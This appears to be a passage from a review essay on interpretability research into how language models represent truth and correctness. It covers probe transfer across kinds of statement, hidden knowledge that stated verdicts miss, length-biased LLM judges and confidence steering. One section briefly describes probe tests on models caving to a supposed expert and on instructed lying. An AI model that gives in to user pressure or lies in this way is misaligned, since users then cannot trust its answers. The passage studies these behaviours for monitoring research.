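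For Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, and the AUC fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Separation also fell on three harder sets of questions, most steeply on MMLU, a broad exam. Across models, the decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, and there was almost none in Gemma-3-4B. Translating statements hurt the probes' performance more than the translations' predictability would suggest, but negating them did not hurt it. The negation result suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann found a fault in the trained probes rather than in what the models represent.

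Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow. But a typo in a name, or a clumsy machine translation, may instead make it harder to tell what the statement is about. The model's stated true-or-false verdicts also got worse, and on simple statements they did so even faster than the probes. The experiment doesn't test whether typos in questions also make the models worse at generating the same facts, so the weakness may not be specific to verifying.

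### Recalled facts, counts and sums

Statements with similar wording can also take different amounts of work to check. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied that work in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Their easiest statements place one city in a country. Harder ones require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A third group is sums with one, two or three operations. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the three smaller or similar-sized models they tested showed the same limit on harder factual statements.

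In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on those statements, but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, ranking false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Bürger and colleagues analysed a layer where this change was under way, so their pair of directions may describe a stage in the model's processing.

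Sums and counts became separable only in later layers, which fits the earlier finding that models compute sums late. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities with an AUC of 0.96. That is a striking amount of transfer between arithmetic and geography. It didn't extend to harder problems, however:

- A probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.
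- A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. The model can judge a list of two without counting, by checking each city separately.
- A probe trained on the lists of five themselves scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the right count, though not along the direction for the shorter lists.

The separation weakened once a list had three cities. Poulis and colleagues didn't record the models' own answers, so the directions may be weaker partly because the models couldn't count reliably without writing anything down. The harder statements are also longer, which could contribute to the weakening.

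When the prompt began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:", the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one found when the model read without being asked for a judgement. Differently worded requests for a judgement produced directions close to one another. These requests also improved transfer from sums to facts, raising the AUC to 1.00 for probes trained on one-step sums and 0.96 for those trained on two-step sums.

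The probe may be detecting the "Yes" or "No" that the model is about to write, rather than an evaluator switching on. Any statement that calls for the same reply would share that signal, however the model reached its verdict. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for plain reading. The request to judge does seem to matter, though, because a meaningless opening sentence followed by "Answer:" moved the direction less and didn't improve transfer.

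### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that language models have both general and specific truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

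Probes trained on ordinary truth worked badly on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. In the first kind, the model answered a science question, then switched to a different answer that a supposed expert preferred. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. The probes tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations very well in this second case, since tracking literal truth should have given an AUC near 0 and tracking the user's expectations should have given one near 1.

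A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that narrower training had missed it. Such a direction does exist geometrically, but it doesn't require a shared representation. Suppose facts score +1 or −1 along direction A depending on whether they are true, and answers to the pushy expert score +1 or −1 along an unrelated direction B depending on whether they are honest. A probe that adds the two scores separates both sets perfectly, and 8,192 dimensions leave plenty of room for such sums.

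They also looked for directions specific to one kind of statement. They found directions that worked for every kind, deleted them from the activations, and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were accurate on their own kind of statement and close to chance on the rest. So even if part of the signal is shared, each kind of truth has some signal of its own.

To see which directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it considered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in

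log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer of the same type)

Specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5% on average (0.05 in log-odds), and the general direction lowered them by about 7% (0.07 in log-odds). Both effects are small, and the test favours the specific directions because many of them came from factual statements. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones, which would make it useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

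The specific directions came from true and false statements that someone had supplied, yet they changed how likely the model was to produce a correct answer. If only a separate verifier had used those directions, the probabilities of generated answers should have stayed the same.

Training can also make a model represent different kinds of truth more separately. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a truth signal detected giving in to the expert with an AUC of 0.74 before training as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards. The number of evaluators a model seems to have may therefore depend as much on its training as on the nature of judgement.

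### One evaluator, several or a mixture

The evidence favours evaluators that are partly shared, to a degree that varies with the kind of judgement. Judgements of simple recalled facts share a good deal, while longer calculations and social pressure depend more on their own signals. A single evaluator for everything is hard to defend because, in most of the models, removing the part that grades grammar and similarity barely changed judgements of fact, and probes for ordinary truth miss cases where a model gives in to a confident user. Completely separate evaluators are no easier to defend, because a probe trained on the sizes of numbers also recognises correct Spanish translations.

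The trouble with a graded mixture is that it fits almost any pattern of transfer. Ying and colleagues appear to offer something firmer, a measure of similarity between two probes that predicts how well one will work on the other's statements, with an R² of 0.98. If w₁ and w₂ are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations on the test statements, the measure is

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

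This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. One of them was trained on that kind of statement and is nearly always right, so a probe that correlates with it will usually be right too. The same relation appeared in simulated data with no language model. The correlation describes transfer accurately, but computing it requires a trained probe for each kind of truth, so it can't predict in advance which kinds will share a direction.

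The shared part may also have more to do with knowledge than with checking. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared probes limited to one direction with probes using all the activations, in 14 small models. The one-direction probes fell further behind as models failed to produce a larger share of the facts. A single direction thus captures truth best where the model can also generate the answer, as one would expect if generating and verifying draw on the same stored facts. To find a general verifier, researchers would have to remove a shared signal and show that verdicts on facts, sums and grammar all got worse while the model's own answers to the same questions did not.

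## Verdicts a model computes but does not state

A probe can sometimes detect that a model's answer is wrong even though the model, if asked, labels it correct. Several research groups have concluded that language models contain knowledge that their answers don't express. If they are right, a model could contain a good verifier that tests of its stated verdicts would miss. But a probe is trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong, so it may compute something that the model never does.

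### Right answers behind wrong ones

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models with 7 or 8 billion weights answer questions at any length, then trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows AUCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct. P(True) is the model's own rating of its answer, as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments.

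| Task | Scores of the answer's tokens | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

They also sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe rated highest. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including trivia that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. A random pick would seldom be right on such questions, so the probe evidently had some information about which answers were correct. But they didn't compare this with picking by P(True), so the result doesn't show that the model's own verdicts would have missed the correct answers that the probe found.

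A probe can also score well by detecting the topic of a question instead of whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 90% of geography questions and 20% of song questions correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the topic would have an AUC of 0.85.

Comparing answers to the same question rules this out, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did so. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if it was missing. Their measure of knowledge is

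K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which misled Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
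| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked answers better than any score based on the output in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was 40% higher on average, 14% higher for Llama and 57% higher for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

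The practical gain was much smaller. Choosing the answer that the probe rated highest gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for choosing the most common answer. A ranking can improve considerably among the lower-ranked answers without changing which answer comes first. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, the probe's accuracy would have been 32.0%.

For the single-score model, the comparison between the two output-based scores matters more than the probe. In every combination, P(True) ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did, so the models' verdicts ranked candidate answers to the same question differently from their generation probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues' correlations couldn't establish this because they pooled different questions.

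Wording may account for part of the difference. In the Volvo example, every clear reversal between the two scores involves a two-word name, while "BMW" scores higher than "Volvo" on both. Gemma may give "Volvo Buses" a high P(True) and still be more likely to generate something shorter. P(True) also outperformed a version of the generation score that corrects for length, but that correction is crude.

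Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a similar signal in reasoning models, which often reach an answer and then keep working. They trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was right. Most AUCs were above 0.7. The probe for one model with 32 billion weights exceeded 0.9 on the AIME competition, but that test covered only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

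Zhang and colleagues then stopped an 8-billion-weight model as soon as the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being right. This saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use that information efficiently. But the model they stopped early had learned by imitating the written reasoning of a larger one, so it might have copied the larger model's habit of rechecking answers, regardless of what its own activations encoded. They also didn't compare the probe with the model's own verdicts on the same answers.

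### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made that comparison in a logic task. They gave models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked for a YES or NO on whether the conclusion followed. The test had 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, and each invalid one differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not". The conclusions came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas.

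Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe trained on 29 of the structures and tested on the remaining one separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The logit margin between YES and NO separated them with an AUC of 0.887, so much of the information the probe found was already available in the model's output logits.

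Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 5, 6 and 7, and three invalid ones have margins of 2, 3 and 4. The model outputs YES whenever the margin is above 0, so it outputs YES for all six and is right about three. Yet every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one, so the AUC is 1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 4.5 would make all six verdicts correct.

If the invalid conclusion with a margin of 4 had a margin of 5.5 instead, valid conclusions would have the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, an AUC of 0.89, and the best threshold would give five correct verdicts out of six, or 83%. Qwen's real margins follow a similar pattern. They averaged 4.6 standard deviations above 0, and when Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold to about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They chose each threshold without using the proof structure on which they tested it.

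The single-score model predicts this figure. Villuri and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.72 for the margin, and the formula for a well-placed threshold gives Φ(1.72/2), or about 81%. The language model's verdicts were useless because the threshold was badly placed, and repairing them required no second process. The repair is therefore only weak evidence that generating and verifying are separate.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above 0 to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUC of the margin barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

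Wording affected accuracy for the same reason. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93. How well the margins ranked the conclusions varied much less than accuracy did.

Larger models needed less correction. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 was right 93% of the time without any. The 8-billion version scored only 85%, mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin raised its accuracy to 94%. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's in the smallest model, but only about 0.01 higher in these two.

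Even the probe's score of 0.964 overstates how much logical reasoning the smallest model had done. Many invalid conclusions sound implausible by themselves, and when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817. The premises mattered most when an invalid conclusion only swapped who did what, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

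Villuri and colleagues turn the comparison into a diagnosis for models whose stated verdicts are no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Separates right from wrong | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

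The smallest Qwen is mostly miscalibrated and slightly concealed on the logic task. To check that the method doesn't find hidden verdicts everywhere, the researchers designed a maze task with no clues in the wording. An ant starts at the origin and makes moves such as 3 units left and 2 units up, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false position is the true end of some other path, so the position alone doesn't show whether the statement is true. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

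The smallest model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no verdict to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead over the margin was larger than on the logic task, so the model still holds some information about the verdict that its output does not show, even when plausibility is no guide to the answer. But 0.704 is a weak signal, and calling a verdict absent means only that a simple linear probe did not find it.

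A fourth kind of failure doesn't fit the table. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-weight model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model separated valid from invalid almost perfectly but swapped the letters. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but reversing every verdict would.

### Which claims survive

The always-YES result weakens any claim that a model conceals its knowledge when the only evidence is a probe that succeeds where the stated verdict fails. The result also makes it more plausible that, in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments, a bias towards "valid" caused some of the failures to reject repeated arithmetic errors.

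Comparisons based on rankings are stronger evidence, because neither an AUC nor K depends on a threshold. Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues both found that their probes still ranked answers better than P(True) did. So Villuri and colleagues go too far when they say that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output. They showed this for their own logic task, but Gekhman and colleagues found a sizeable gap when models had to recall who published a book, and those models were about as large as the largest Qwen.

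Another of their experiments raises doubts about probes of generated answers. When models had to write the conclusion themselves, probes seemed to predict which conclusions were right, but ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, did at least as well. With strict marking, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text alone.

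The grading method also made the probes look better. In one version, an answer counted as right if it contained enough of the expected keywords, so a probe can predict the grade by detecting wording.

Orgad and colleagues didn't include a baseline of this kind, so some of their probes' success may come from the text. The text is unlikely to explain all of it, because a wrong capital city looks as complete as the right one. This is less of a concern for Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared short names offered as answers to the same question.

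### Judges that prefer the longer answer

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a much larger gap when models chose the better of two answers from pairs in which the worse answer looks more impressive. Fifty models judged each pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the first or second position. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on their activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

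Always choosing the shorter answer in these pairs would have scored 80%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. About half of the probes' original lead over guessing remained.

Two other findings count against the idea that the models computed the right verdict but length overrode it. When the researchers converted each layer's activations directly into a verdict, without training a probe, the verdict on these pairs was wrong at every layer. When they deleted a direction that represented length, the bias towards long answers disappeared but agreement with people didn't improve, as it should have if the bias had been overriding a correct verdict.

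More likely, the activations contain a lot of information about both answers, and a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which parts predict the test's labels. This would also explain why the probes' advantage depended on the test. Across eight sets of comparisons, the probes tended to gain more over the raw verdicts where length better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). When models graded one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes did no better than the grades.

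### Predicting success before there is an answer

Some probes seem to detect a mistake before the model makes it. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion weights and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin recorded the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts in which it hadn't yet stated an answer. A probe on these activations predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.758. Predictions based on the probabilities of the tokens written so far had an AUC of 0.515.

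The model gets hard puzzles wrong more often, so the probe might only have been detecting difficulty. Kirin tested this on 1,164 new questions with an analysis planned in advance. The baseline now included facts about each question, such as its length and how many steps the proof needed.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
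| Both | 0.734 |

The combined gain of 0.053 could be due to chance, since its 95% interval (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero. Much of the apparent foresight could therefore come from detecting which questions are hard.

Kirin also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. The probe gave the right one a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so difficulty can't explain everything. But a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the activations offered no advantage over the text.

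Both seem to have responded to how early an attempt states its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt usually stated its answer before the correct one did. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the others. An early answer is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has judged that answer to be wrong. On school mathematics, the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

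### Whether the model uses the signal

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: a probe can read a preference from a model's activations, changing the activations alters the model's verdict, and the model used the preference to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two and leave the third open. The first two are not closely related, since there was almost no correlation (0.06) between how early in the network an intervention could change a model's verdict and how much a probe improved on that verdict.

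Kirin tried to use the signal by adding directions associated with success to Ouro's activations. None of the seven methods for choosing a direction consistently produced more right answers. The model may still use the signal, because the tests were small and a direction that predicts success needn't cause it.

The causal evidence about confidence is better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, to abstain. They calculated the average difference in activations between questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and questions on which that preference was weak. They then added this difference to the model's activations on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 7.0% of the new questions at one extreme of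 this adjustment and 66.5% at the other.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model uses an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to answer. They clearly found a direction that controls abstaining, but they had defined it by the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so it could simply represent a tendency to avoid option 5, the choice to abstain. The direction was also only weakly related to whether the model's answers were correct. When the model answered a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, and when it answered 93% of them, 53.7% were. The difference would have been much larger if the model had abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

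*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then chose between giving its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average.

Gemma 4 31B showed the same contrast internally. A probe applied just after the model answered, before it learned that it could withhold the answer, predicted whether it would do so with an AUC of about 0.94. A second probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. Some gap is expected, because the choice depends on the model's own computation, while correctness also depends on facts the model may lack. But the two signals lay in nearly perpendicular directions, and they should have overlapped more if the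 model had used the correctness signal to decide. Its readiness to stand by an answer therefore seems to depend largely on something else.

When the model that always says YES must choose between YES and NO, the margin determines its reply, so the information in the margin affects its verdicts once the threshold is in the right place. Villuri and colleagues didn't test whether the extra information that only the probe found, which raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.964, affects anything the model does. They could find out by deleting the direction the probe uses, then measuring whether the model gets worse at judging conclusions, at writing them, or at both.
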